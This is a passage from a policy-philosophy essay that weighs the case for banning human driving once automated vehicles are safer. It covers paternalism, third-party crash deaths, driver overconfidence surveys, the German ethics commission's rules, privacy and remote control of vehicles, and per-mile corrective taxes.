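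An anti-paternalist can still count the deaths of people who weren't driving, 8,553 outside vehicles and 6,065 passengers, as a reason to restrict driving. Some drivers' deaths count too, because another driver caused the crash. Of the people who died in or on vehicles, 56% were in crashes involving more than one vehicle. If that proportion holds for drivers alone, about 13,800 drivers died in such crashes. These tables don't show who caused each crash, but if the other driver was responsible for half of those deaths, that adds about 6,900. The total is then about 21,500, or 55% of all road deaths.

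The share would be 37% if no driver died through another's fault, and 72% if every driver killed in a multi-vehicle crash did. Whether to count passengers is also debatable, since an adult who accepts a lift accepts some risk. Excluding passengers aged 15 and over whose own driver caused the crash would remove about 3,800 deaths, on the same assumptions, and lower the share from 55% to 45%.

The third-party share of deaths has probably grown. Pedestrians and cyclists made up 15% of deaths in 1996 and 21% in 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). Cars have become much better at protecting their occupants, but those improvements don't help the people they hit.

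Preventing drivers' own deaths might justify a ban without paternalism, but only for deaths in crashes between vehicles. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an influential essay from the early 1970s, distinguishes paternalism from laws that give people something they all want but can't get by acting alone. His example is a forty-hour limit on the working week, which workers might favour even though each would be tempted to work longer. Drivers might likewise vote for a ban that binds them too, because each would be safer if the others stopped driving. This reasoning doesn't extend to single-vehicle crashes, because a driver who fears running off the road into a tree can take an AV whatever anyone else does.

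### Mistaken choices and informed ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses an example from Mill to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him anyway.

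The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, but he held that a choice deserves protection only if it is voluntary enough, and that it must be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or more permanent. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a factual mistake relevant to the decision makes a choice less voluntary. Suppose a woman refuses an automated vehicle because she believes she drives more safely than it does. If she is wrong, a soft paternalist has grounds to correct her. If she knows the odds and prefers to drive, only hard paternalism could justify stopping her for her own sake.

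In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly defends coercion because people reason so badly that their choices often defeat their own goals. Her argument gives some reason to restrict a commuter who overrates her driving and wants above all to get home alive, but much less reason to restrict someone whose goal is to drive.

### How good drivers think they are

The case for soft paternalism depends on whether drivers are mistaken about how safely they drive. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%.

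That sounds wildly overconfident, but some of it could be true. In the earlier example, one driver in ten has most of the crashes, so each of the other nine can correctly say that crashes would halve if everyone drove like them. The researchers also acknowledge that the scale gave people no way to rate themselves worse than average.

Their second study avoided both problems by asking 896 people what share of US drivers they were safer than. However unevenly crashes are spread, only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median answer was 76%, so half the respondents placed themselves in about the safest quarter of drivers. If the sample represents the country's drivers, at least a quarter of them overrate themselves, though the survey data don't identify which ones.

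People who rated themselves highly also demanded more of AVs. In the first study, only 11% said they would ride in an AV that was 10% safer than the average driver. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most US drivers in an online sample wanted an AV to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads. A survey in the journal Risk Analysis found that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they cut traffic deaths by at least 75% (*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*, 2018).

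The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that someone who drives much better than average can reasonably turn down an AV that is only 10% safer than average. But Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average. Even if the median respondent in the first study is right about her driving and has 66% fewer crashes than average, Waymo's cars would have only about half as many as she does. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why she would refuse to ride in one. Either she doesn't know or believe the figures, or she cares about something besides safety.

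The third study, run online in 2018 with 1,925 participants, tested the effects of correcting people's overconfidence. The researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, and gave driving as one example. That half placed themselves at the 61st percentile for safety on average, against the 73rd for the other half. They were also more willing to ride with a human driver of modest ability, but the safety they demanded of an AV did not differ significantly. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and an AV to be safer than 79%.

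This result makes soft paternalism a poor basis for a ban. Someone who would accept a human driver but not an equally safe machine isn't mistaken about safety, since the question holds safety equal. She may dislike having no control, or mind a death by machine more than a death by human error. A defender of a ban could reply that a screen of text rarely changes how people feel about a risk. Dworkin admitted that he often didn't fasten his seat belt, although he knew the odds, because he didn't appreciate them "in an emotionally genuine manner".

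Even so, the remedy for that would be to inform people better, such as by showing drivers their own crash risk beside an AV's or giving them a few free rides. Shariff and colleagues note that nervous passengers often become comfortable once they are in the car. They also warn that their respondents were answering questions about a hypothetical technology. Now that many people use robotaxis, researchers could study what people choose after riding in one instead of asking them to imagine what they would choose.

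### Seat belts and helmets

Most countries already override informed choices about road safety by requiring adults to wear seat belts, even if they understand the risk of going without. If these laws are fair, a defender of a ban on human driving can argue that the state may also protect people by requiring them to use a safer automated vehicle.

Dworkin defends seat belt laws on the ground that people, knowing they are sometimes weak-willed, ignorant or careless, would rationally agree to let the state protect them in limited ways, much as they take out insurance. But he doubts they would agree to every protection. Wearing a belt is a trivial restriction that leaves the drive as enjoyable as before, while a ban on mountain climbing would take away something that may be central to a person's life. A driving ban would be like the climbing ban for people who love driving. It would be like a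 belt law for people who would happily be passengers, but they would need little compelling to stop driving.

He adds that the authorities must prove the danger and use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs more. These limits favour making human driving safer over ending it. NHTSA reports that 48% of the car and light-truck occupants who died in 2024 and whose belt use police could establish were unbelted, although about 91% of adults in front seats wear belts. A state that wanted to protect drivers from themselves could start by getting more of them to wear seat belts.

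Arneson defends hard paternalism more directly. He argues that every right protects an interest, and that a law may set back that interest greatly or hardly at all. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important choice both override a person's judgement about her own good, but he thinks it would be fanatical to treat them alike. In his view, the state may act when the benefit to the person is large and the intrusion is slight.

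A driving ban meets those conditions less well than a seat belt law. In 2024, drivers of vehicles other than motorcycles died at a rate of about 0.57 per 100 million miles, so someone who drives half a million miles has about 1 chance in 350 of dying while driving. If an AV removed 80% of that risk and each death took away forty years of life, she would gain about a month on average. Many people would give up driving for an extra month. But for someone who has loved driving all her life, the intrusion isn't slight, and a month is not the enormous benefit Arneson has in mind.

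Jessica Flanigan argues in *Seat Belt Mandates and Paternalism* (2017) that seat belt laws are unjust. She reasons that officials shouldn't use force to stop an autonomous choice that doesn't harm others, and that riding unbelted is such a choice. She concedes that belt laws may prevent up to 3,000 US deaths a year, but she thinks individuals can weigh the risk better than officials, that police enforce the laws more harshly against racial minorities, and that the laws treat adults like children.

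Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are Seatbelt Mandates Unduly Paternalistic?* identifies the weak point in Flanigan's argument as her claim that nobody else suffers, since an unbelted body can hit other people in the car. Flanigan cites a study that put their added risk of death at 20%, compares this to the risk of riding with an inexperienced driver, and says that many passengers consent to it. The essay replies that 20% isn't trivial and that children, elderly people and young men under peer pressure can't easily refuse the ride. This reply also supports counting passengers among the third parties whom human drivers endanger.

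Even if Flanigan is right about seat belts, her argument applies only to choices that don't harm others, and driving on a shared road plainly can. Opponents of a ban need a separate reason to think the harm is too small to matter.

Some defenders of belt and helmet laws avoid the charge of paternalism by pointing to burdens on others. Rhode Island's highest court upheld a helmet law partly because injured riders could end up as "public charges", reasoning that Dworkin found dubious. Dorf mentions the children a rider without a helmet may orphan. Flanigan answers that if people have a right to medical care, they keep it after a bad choice, just as protesters against the police keep their right to police protection. The argument about burdens on others is also too broad, since it would equally justify banning skiing or an unhealthy diet.

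Seat belt laws are also a precedent for making people accept a small risk for their own protection, and *Vaccination, risks, and freedom* compares them with vaccine mandates in this respect. But seat belts protect nearly everyone who wears them, while automated vehicles would not make the best drivers safer.

### Three cases

Suppose a man drives alone at night on a desert road, with nobody else for miles. If he crashes, only he will suffer, so the only direct reason to stop him is paternalistic. Deaths in solo crashes aren't rare. People in or on vehicles that crashed without hitting another vehicle made up 34% of US road deaths in 2024, though some were passengers and many of the roads were not empty. A ban on human driving could exempt roads that maps show are nearly always empty. A legislator might still include the man for convenience, since drivers must stop at red lights even when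 nobody is coming, but it is harder to predict when a pedestrian will appear at a light than to identify which roads are nearly always empty.

A motorcyclist is in far more danger than he would be in a car, and much of the risk he creates falls on him. But 60% of motorcyclist deaths in 2024 resulted mainly from a collision with another moving vehicle. Since Waymo's cars injure far fewer motorcyclists than human drivers do, replacing car drivers with AVs would probably make motorcycling safer without restricting it. An anti-paternalist might therefore ban people from driving cars in a city but let them ride motorcycles there, provided the motorcycles put pedestrians at little enough risk. The added danger of riding a motorcycle is mostly to the rider, who has accepted it.

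A mother who drives her six-year-old to school imposes risk on someone who can't consent. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and protecting a child from a parent's driving isn't paternalism towards the parent, any more than a child-seat law is. In 2024, 722 passengers under 15 died on US roads. The state could therefore let adults drive alone but require them to use an AV, where one is available, when they carry children. The risk to each child is small, and parents may take children skiing or swimming, but this rule would still be easier to defend than a general ban because parents could drive whenever they had no children with them.

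### What is left of a ban

Leaving out paternalist reasons weakens the cost-benefit argument more than it weakens arguments from rights. Sparrow and Howard's argument is almost unaffected because it rests on danger to third parties. Dorf counts all the lives saved, a benefit the previous section valued at roughly $1,600 a year for each driver who had to stop. An anti-paternalist may count only 45% to 55% of the deaths prevented, which reduces the benefit to between $700 and $900. Most bored commuters would still lose less than that by giving up driving, but the number of enthusiasts who would lose more than the benefit would increase.

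A ban on selling cars that people can drive would restrict manufacturers rather than drivers, but it would still be paternalistic to the extent that its purpose is to protect the buyers. Dworkin calls it impure paternalism when the law restricts one group to protect another that could protect itself, as a ban on making cigarettes would.

The non-paternalistic case for restricting human driving is stronger in cities than in the countryside. According to NHTSA, people outside vehicles made up 31% of urban traffic deaths in 2024, but only 9% of rural ones. Applying the national proportions for passengers and multi-vehicle crashes to both areas, someone who rejects paternalism could count about 60% of urban deaths and 47% of rural ones toward that case. The true gap may be wider or narrower because crash types differ between the two areas. Cities are also where AVs now work, so a ban would be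 most practical where it depends least on paternalism.

A driving ban could be justified even without the half of its benefit that goes to drivers themselves, if the remaining reasons are strong enough. An anti-paternalist may still count the deaths of other people, about 21,500 a year, and if AVs prevented 80% of these, they would save about 17,000 lives annually. By comparison, crashes with a drunk driver killed 11,904 people in 2024, including the drunk drivers. But a law against drunk driving asks people to give up only the trips they make drunk, while a driving ban would apply to every trip, however careful the driver. Opponents who object only to paternalism have to explain why preventing 17,000 deaths of other people a year wouldn't justify a ban.

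## What people lose when they may not drive

The arguments so far may undervalue driving. Bhargava and Berkey considered the pleasure of driving and judged its loss modest. Other writers think driving also gives people a skill, a means of self-expression, responsibility for their own actions, and the ability to go somewhere without asking anyone.

*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) offers a way to sort these goods, using three levels of control from the traffic psychologist John Michon. Operational control is steering and using the pedals. Tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning and stopping. Strategic control covers whether to travel, where to go, and which route and vehicle to take. An AV takes over the first two and leaves its passenger most of the third, although a ban on human driving would also remove the choice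 of vehicle.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much of each good would survive a ban.

| What driving gives | On a private track | In a simulator | Choosing the route in an AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of handling a car | Mostly kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| Pleasure of a road trip | Lost | Lost | Partly kept |
| Skill | Car control kept, reading traffic lost | Partly kept | Lost |
| Self-expression | Partly kept | Partly kept | Mostly lost |
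| Responsibility for people nearby | Mostly lost | Lost | Partly kept |
| Going somewhere without asking | Lost | Lost | Depends on who owns the AV |

### Pleasure, skill and self-expression

A driver who loves fast corners can enjoy them more on a track than on a road. But tracks charge for entry, few people live near one, and driving on one doesn't take you anywhere. Someone who drives along the coast on Sundays could still ride there in an AV or drive on a track, but could no longer drive along the coast.

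Some enthusiasts would happily use both kinds of car. In *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (CleanTechnica, 2020), Jennifer Sensiba says she would let a machine drive when she is tired but wants the wheel when she knows she is fit to drive. That is sensible if she judges her fitness well, but the surveys in the previous section suggest that many drivers overrate themselves. A rule that relied on each driver's own judgement would therefore let some of the least fit people drive.

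The best-known defence of driving as a skill is Matthew Crawford's book *Why We Drive* (2020). Crawford, a philosopher who has worked as a motorcycle mechanic, argues that driving is one of the few everyday activities in which ordinary people still exercise judgement and accept risk for themselves. He also values how drivers cooperate by reading one another's intentions, which he regards as a small exercise in self-government. He distrusts the technology companies that want to take over driving.

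Tracks could preserve much of what Crawford admires about driving, since the amateur races and demolition derbies he writes warmly about already happen away from ordinary traffic. But the cooperation between strangers needs a public road, and it also involves pedestrians and children, who never agreed to take part and who suffer most when a driver misreads them.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that driving is a moral experience, and that people express themselves in how they steer, accelerate and brake. A driver can show care for cyclists by hanging back, or contempt by squeezing past. Driving on a track can't replace this, because a track has no cyclists. But a driver's consideration matters to a cyclist mainly because the driver could hurt her, and she would probably give up that consideration to be safer.

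An AV could let its passengers choose some aspects of how it drives, such as how much room to leave when passing a bicycle. Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that adjusting settings would give people enough control to satisfy the demands of autonomy. It would at least let passengers show consideration for other road users, and a regulator could forbid reckless settings.

### Responsibility for one's own acts

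In *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, the philosopher Simona Chiodo argues that people hand decisions to machines partly to escape blame. She starts from Kant's view that autonomous people act on laws they give themselves and can therefore deserve punishment. A being without that capacity, he thought, has only the freedom of a turnspit, which keeps turning once someone has wound it up.

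Her evidence comes from office work rather than driving. She repeatedly asked Google to correct the university it listed for her, and each time got the same automatic refusal. She also sat on a committee that used automated systems to assess academics' publications, although the members knew the systems mishandled unusual cases. She thinks the committee kept using them partly so that its members could blame the system when something went wrong.

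The examples show how automation can leave an injured person with nobody to complain to. The law can prevent this with AVs by holding the company responsible. The German commission discussed below says accountability should shift from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules.

The argument that automation makes the passenger herself less responsible is weaker. Someone who takes an AV because she doesn't want to endanger strangers is acting on a law she has given herself, so Kant would have no reason to compare her to a turnspit, which moves only because it has been wound up. A ban would make her do the same thing whether or not she cared about strangers. That removes a chance to act well by choice, but so does every law against dangerous conduct, and few people would legalize drunk driving to let drivers stay sober by choice.

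### Going somewhere without asking

Independence is harder to replace. Engineering Ethics Blog (2019) describes how the car changed American life, especially for women, by letting people leave whenever they liked without depending on train timetables or other people. It adds that an AV might seem to preserve this freedom, since the car would take its owner wherever she told it to.

The AVs now in service are taxis that passengers don't own or control. A company decides where they go, what they cost and whom they carry. A woman leaving a violent partner might need to travel at three in the morning to a village outside the service area, without creating a record on an account he can read. An old car she could drive herself would serve her better than a robotaxi, even if the robotaxi were safer.

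A right to reliable, private transport is different from a right to drive. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tries to derive a right to drive from less disputed rights, such as freedom of movement, and fails. Freedom of movement is a poor foundation because someone who can take an automated vehicle anywhere can still move freely. Kranak then defends a right to drive by its consequences, considering both paternalistic reasons for denying it and the burdens that driving places on others. A right defended on those grounds could weaken if the consequences changed.

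Sensiba suggests a better argument from freedom of movement. People who can't trust AVs would travel less if AVs were the only way to travel. This is a reason to exempt people with a severe fear of AVs, or to keep good trains and buses running, but not to exempt people who simply prefer to drive.

### The German rule

Germany has the most developed official position. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of fourteen people chaired by former constitutional judge Udo di Fabio. Its members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop and the president of ADAC, the country's main motoring club. The commission published twenty rules in 2017.

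Under the sixth rule, introducing highly automated systems may be a social and ethical duty if it would reduce harm. However, legally requiring people to use fully automated systems, or making those systems inescapable in practice, is "ethically questionable if it entails submission to technological imperatives". The reason given in brackets is that the state must not reduce a person to a mere element in a network.

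In the official German text, the commission calls such a duty *bedenklich*, meaning that it gives cause for concern, only if it brings submission to technological imperatives. The rule therefore doesn't object to every ban on human driving, though people sometimes read it that way. The commission doesn't define submission to technological imperatives, and if every duty to ride in a machine counts, the condition adds nothing. The condition narrows the rule if submission means being subject to a system that controls all traffic centrally and gives passengers no say. The thirteenth rule separately treats such a system as questionable where it can't rule out total surveillance or manipulation of the vehicles. On this second reading, a city could require AVs that went where passengers told them and kept few records.

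In its discussion, the commission goes further than the rule. It says a mandate would severely limit people's opportunities for development, including their enjoyment of driving, and that a general gain in safety could not justify it on its own. It adds, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." That claim is right, but it leaves room for putting safety first in some cases. The fourth rule itself requires lawmakers to balance personal freedom against the freedom and safety of others.

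The commission mistakenly treats danger to others as if it were danger to oneself. It warns against a state that stops people making unreasonable choices "supposedly in the best interests of the citizen", and gives aggressive driving and exceeding the advisory speed limit as examples. It also says people must keep the right to get into their cars when they are tired, and compares them to patients whom a care robot forces to take medicine. But a patient who refuses medicine mostly harms himself, while a driver who falls asleep may kill other people.

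Elsewhere the commission accepts an argument that could support a mandate. It says software designed to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, and it compares this to compulsory vaccination. A ban on human driving would also lower most people's risk, but not equally, since the best drivers might be worse off.

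The German government took a firmer position than its commission. In the action plan it sent to parliament that August, it promised that nobody would be forced to use automated driving systems (Bundesregierung, 2017). The promise appears in a passage about winning public acceptance, and a later government could drop it without breaking a statute.

In a Volkswagen interview quoted by CleanTechnica, Di Fabio said he thinks the state must promote technology that significantly reduces accidents but must leave people free to decide whether to give up the steering wheel. Asked whether insurers might end human driving by making it too expensive, he said it was possible and that society would have to decide whether to accept it. The sixth rule's concern about making automated driving practically inescapable covers that case too, so a government can't satisfy the rule merely by not banning human driving.

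### People who cannot drive now

The same concern for independence counts strongly in favour of AVs. About 100 million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States have no driving licence, and about 35 million of those are 16 or older. Some of these 35 million have chosen not to drive, but others are blind, are too ill or frail to drive, or can't afford to. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated from a 2017 survey that 25.5 million Americans had disabilities that made travelling outside the home difficult, and that 3.6 million of them didn't leave home at all. Some of the 25.5 million do drive.

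Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that people who are unable to drive need full automation. A blind man can't act as the backup driver for a car that sometimes needs one, but with a fully automated car he could get to work, a clinic or a friend's house without arranging a lift. This puts two kinds of autonomy in conflict, because sharing the driving preserves a person's control over the steering, but full automation better supports the freedom to lead a good life.

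A company deciding whether to build a car with a steering wheel faces a real conflict, but a legislator faces a less serious one. The blind man gains his freedom when AVs arrive, whether or not his neighbour may still drive, so his interests support allowing and subsidising AVs much more clearly than banning human driving. A ban could help him indirectly, by making the streets safer to walk along and giving companies enough customers to serve his suburb.

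Restricting human driving could also hurt people who already can't drive. Many of them depend on a relative who drives them and also carries the shopping, folds the wheelchair and waits at the hospital. If the law stopped a daughter from driving her father to places AVs didn't serve, he would lose more freedom than she would. Even where AVs run, a car that stops at the kerb is little use to someone who needs help to reach it. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that AVs won't increase inclusion if companies design them for wealthy, able-bodied customers.

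Non-drivers also show that a person can lead an autonomous life without driving. Nobody thinks a blind woman is less of a moral agent because she takes taxis. She does lack reliable transport, and drivers under a ban would have the same complaint if AVs served them badly.

### Surveillance, remote control and lost skill

A journey in an AV leaves records that authorities can sometimes obtain. Under Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles, the federal motor transport authority can request data including a vehicle's location, speed and times of use, particularly for research into accidents (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022, *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*). Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and the Phoenix area had used search warrants to obtain video from driverless cars.

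Driving yourself no longer guarantees privacy either. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations and records of their hard braking, and selling them without proper consent. Owners can avoid this by keeping an older car, but a ban on human driving would remove that option. Under the German commission's fifteenth rule, people share their data voluntarily only if they have a serious alternative. If the law required everyone to travel in AVs, passengers' consent to a company's privacy terms would hardly be voluntary, so the law would have to limit what companies record and how long they keep it.

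Remote control raises a similar problem. The German law requires a person, called the technical oversight, who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve some of its manoeuvres. When deactivated, the vehicle stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights. Kriebitz and colleagues compare this power to deactivate the vehicle to a kill switch. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* calls the idea that driverless cars involve no people a fundamental misconception, because many problems will need somebody to assess the scene and direct the car remotely.

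Remote help increases what a passenger can do when her car has stopped in front of a fallen tree, but the same remote control also threatens her freedom. A government could use it to keep cars away from a protest, and a company could use it against a customer who owed money. Police can stop a human driver too, but they have to find her first. The German law requires vehicles to counteract remote instructions that would endanger other road users, but this doesn't protect a passenger from an instruction that is safe but unjust. The law also applies mainly to public and commercial fleets, and it rules out wide use in remote areas because it requires a stable connection. A failure that stops a whole fleet at once, which a later section discusses, would strand far more people if nobody could drive.

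The German commission also worried that people would lose skills they no longer practised, and mentioned medical operations as well as driving. There is some evidence for this in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

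For drivers, the closest evidence concerns attention rather than lasting skill. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* cites several studies in which people in highly automated cars were slow to take over when they had to. This counts against a compromise in which the car drives itself and the person stays ready to take over.

Losing the skill of driving would matter mainly under a partial ban, when people would still sometimes need it. Someone who rode in AVs around a city all year and then drove a rented car through the mountains would be out of practice on the roads that require the most skill. A partial ban might therefore make human driving more dangerous where it remained legal. Refresher lessons or simulator sessions could reduce that danger, and people who still drove every week could skip them.

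### Reconciling a ban with a love of driving

Müller and Gogoll expected car enthusiasts to resist a ban, so in the last part of *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* they propose a way to reconcile the moral case for a ban with people's fondness for driving. Since they would ban human-driven cars only from regular traffic, there are two broad ways to do this. People can drive somewhere separate, or the car can remove the extra danger while a person drives it.

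Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, predicts that even without a law, human driving will survive only in a few places where enthusiasts keep it going, as hobbyists do with steam trains. The comparison is a little discouraging for drivers, because very few steam enthusiasts get to drive the train. Still, the places set aside for driving could include more than race tracks. On certain mornings, a county could open a scenic road to drivers and close it to AV passengers, walkers and cyclists, so that the drivers would endanger mostly one another.

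Volkswagen has worked on the second approach under the name Guardian Angel. OPENERS's *The VW Group's Vision for an Autonomous Driving Society* describes a system that leaves the driver in control most of the time and intervenes when necessary. A Volkswagen developer said that users find it difficult to know how to respond when the system intervenes. To learn more, the company had people who don't normally drive on racing circuits test the system on one.

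A guardian system that made a human driver as safe as an AV would largely remove the moral objection to her driving, because she would no longer be adding unnecessary danger. She would keep the pleasure of driving, most of her control over the car, and the freedom to go where she liked.

But a guardian that brakes only at the last moment won't match an AV's safety, because much of safe driving happens before an emergency, as the Santa Monica crash suggests. The guardian would also have to limit speed near schools and keep a safe distance from cyclists. Each limit takes away some tactical control, until the driver has little to do but steer. Santoni de Sio and Fossa add that a speed control nobody could override, even in an emergency, would raise its own problem for autonomy. Regulators could test guardian systems by the measure they use for AVs, injuries to other people per mile.

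### Can the value of driving outweigh the risk?

Dakota Digital Academy argues that a duty to use self-driving cars would limit people's freedom, so claiming that such a duty exists requires extraordinary evidence. That seems the right standard for a rule that would forbid all human driving. But a person who drives also exposes her neighbours to a risk they didn't choose.

That risk depends on how far she drives, while most of the value she gets from driving may come from a small share of her miles. Suppose a man takes an AV to work and drives 1,000 miles a year for pleasure. The previous section estimated that about 55% of road deaths count as harm to third parties. If AVs would prevent 80% of those, his driving adds roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance each year that a third party dies. At $13 million a death, as before, that risk comes to about $60 a year. For someone who drives 12,000 miles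 a year, mostly to work, it comes to about $750. Including injuries would increase both figures.

Many enthusiasts would pay far more than $60 a year to keep their Sunday drives. If ten million people each drove 1,000 miles a year, they would cause about 50 avoidable deaths of other people, compared with the 17,000 deaths that might be avoided if nobody drove. Sparrow and Howard could reply that 50 deaths for amusement are still 50 too many, and that people who want to drive should go to a track. Whether they are right depends on whether a pleasure people can't get any other way justifies some danger to others. We accept that it does for dog owners, whose pets sometimes bite strangers, and it is hard to see why driving should be different when the added risk is this small.

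The value of a limited amount of driving can outweigh the risk to others when the drivers care about it a great deal. The same isn't true of most commuting, which accounts for far more miles and which many drivers would gladly give up. This favours restrictions that start with busy streets and routine trips and leave some quiet roads open to people who want to drive on them.

People can value the independence that driving gives them without enjoying the drive. That independence gives the state a reason to make sure that AVs are available, affordable and private before it restricts anyone's driving, and to exempt people whom AVs serve badly, such as a daughter who drives her disabled father.

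The hardest case is a taxi driver who is proud of his work and drives 30,000 miles a year. He may be as attached to driving as any enthusiast, but by the same calculation his avoidable risk to others comes to about $1,900 a year. An exemption for 1,000 miles of Sunday driving would not let him keep his job, so he would lose his living as well as work he enjoys. Hancock expects automation to reach professional drivers first, so many of them may lose their work before any legislature votes on a ban. Money and retraining could replace the income, but probably not the pride he takes in knowing the city better than his passengers do.

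## Taxes, insurance and liability as alternatives to a ban

A ban treats indifferent commuters and driving enthusiasts alike, and officials can't reliably tell who would miss driving. If the state instead charged people for the extra danger their driving puts on others, indifferent commuters would have a reason to stop, while enthusiasts could pay and continue. Economists call a charge like this, set equal to the cost a choice imposes on other people, a corrective tax.

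### Working out the tax

The tax on a mile of human driving should equal the cost to other people of the deaths that an AV would have avoided over the same mile:

tax per mile = V × s × (h − a)

V is the value of preventing one death, s is the share of people killed who are not the driver responsible, and h and a are the deaths per mile for human-driven and automated vehicles.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, puts the value of a statistical life (V) at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. Economists derive this figure from what people will give up to reduce small risks to themselves, and it doesn't measure what anyone's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they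 would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

The breakdown of victims in an earlier section puts s at about 0.55. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 gives h as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Assuming, as before, that AVs prevent four-fifths of deaths, a is 0.22. The tax is then:

$14,200,000 × 0.55 × (1.10 − 0.22) ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ $0.069

That is about 7 cents a mile, or $825 for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

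| Inputs | Cents per mile | Cost of 12,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.9 | $825 |
| V of $13 million, s of one half, 2024 death rate (1.19) | 6.2 | $745 |
| Adult passengers of the driver at fault not counted (s = 0.45) | 5.6 | $675 |
| AVs prevent only half of deaths | 4.3 | $515 |
| AVs drive half their miles empty | 5.2 | $620 |
| Rhode Island's death rate (0.47) | 2.9 | $350 |
| New Mexico's death rate (1.59) | 9.9 | $1,190 |

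Empty miles lower the tax because they add to the danger of each robotaxi trip. Taxing every vehicle for its own danger would be simpler, at 8.6 cents a mile for a human-driven car and 1.7 cents for an AV, even when it is empty. This would also give robotaxi companies a reason to cut their empty miles.

Pedestrians are plainly third parties, so the cost of their deaths can support a tax without relying on the 55%. The Governors Highway Safety Association estimated that drivers killed slightly more than 3,000 pedestrians in the first half of 2025, at a cost of more than $40 billion, as reported in Streetsblog USA's *The Financial Costs of the Pedestrian Death Crisis Are Still Stratospheric* (2026). By NHTSA's figures, Americans drove about 1.64 trillion miles in those months, so pedestrian deaths alone cost about 2.4 cents per mile. If AVs prevented four-fifths of them, that would justify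 a tax of about 2 cents per mile before counting any other victims.

Counting injuries would raise the tax substantially. ATSSA's *Traffic fatalities up 25% from a decade earlier* reports an estimate by TRIP, a transport research nonprofit, that fatal and serious crashes cost the United States nearly $1.9 trillion. Deaths account for roughly $540 billion of that if we value the approximately 41,000 deaths in 2023 at $13.2 million each. If injuries fell on other people in the same proportion as deaths, and AVs prevented the same share of them, the tax would be about 24 cents a mile. This figure is too high because insurers already pay for many injuries.

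A tax of 7 or 24 cents a mile would change little at today's robotaxi fares. For Carl, the cleaner with the old car, driving the three miles to work costs about 85 cents and a Waymo about $19.69. The tax would add 21 or 72 cents to his drive. He would keep driving, and an economist would say he should, because the danger he would spare other people by switching is worth far less than the extra $19 he would pay. By the same reasoning, a ban at today's fares would cost Carl much more than it saved everyone else. The tax would start to matter when an automated ride cost only slightly more than driving.

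### What one more car costs everyone else

Crashes between cars complicate the idea that each driver causes a certain amount of harm. Suppose one driver runs a red light and hits another car that had a green light. Only the first driver is at fault, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway. Each driver's decision to drive therefore led to the full damage to both cars, yet the drivers and their insurers pay for that damage only once.

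Crash costs should grow faster than traffic because more than 70% of US crashes involve several vehicles. If 30% of crashes involved one car and 70% involved two, an extra driver would add 0.3 + (2 × 0.7) = 1.7 times the average driver's crash costs, so 1% more driving would raise total costs by 1.7%.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, tested this with state records of insurance premiums and insurers' payouts from 1987 to 1995. They modelled the crash cost per vehicle, r, as a function of traffic density, D, which is the number of vehicle miles driven per mile of lane:

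r = c₁ + c₂D + c₃D²

The constant c₁ represents crashes that involve no other vehicle, and the other terms represent crashes that need one or two other vehicles nearby. Comparing crowded states with empty ones could mislead because their roads differ, so the study also examined how costs changed within each state as its traffic grew.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated that a typical extra driver in California raised other people's insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The average driver there was paying $744 for liability and collision cover. They put the extra cost at $561 in Kentucky and about $10 in North Dakota, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. They calculated that a matching national tax would have raised $220 billion in 1996 if no one had driven less in response, compared with the $163 billion that all the states collected in income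 taxes. The *Erratum* they published in 2007 is also relevant to setting a tax from these numbers.

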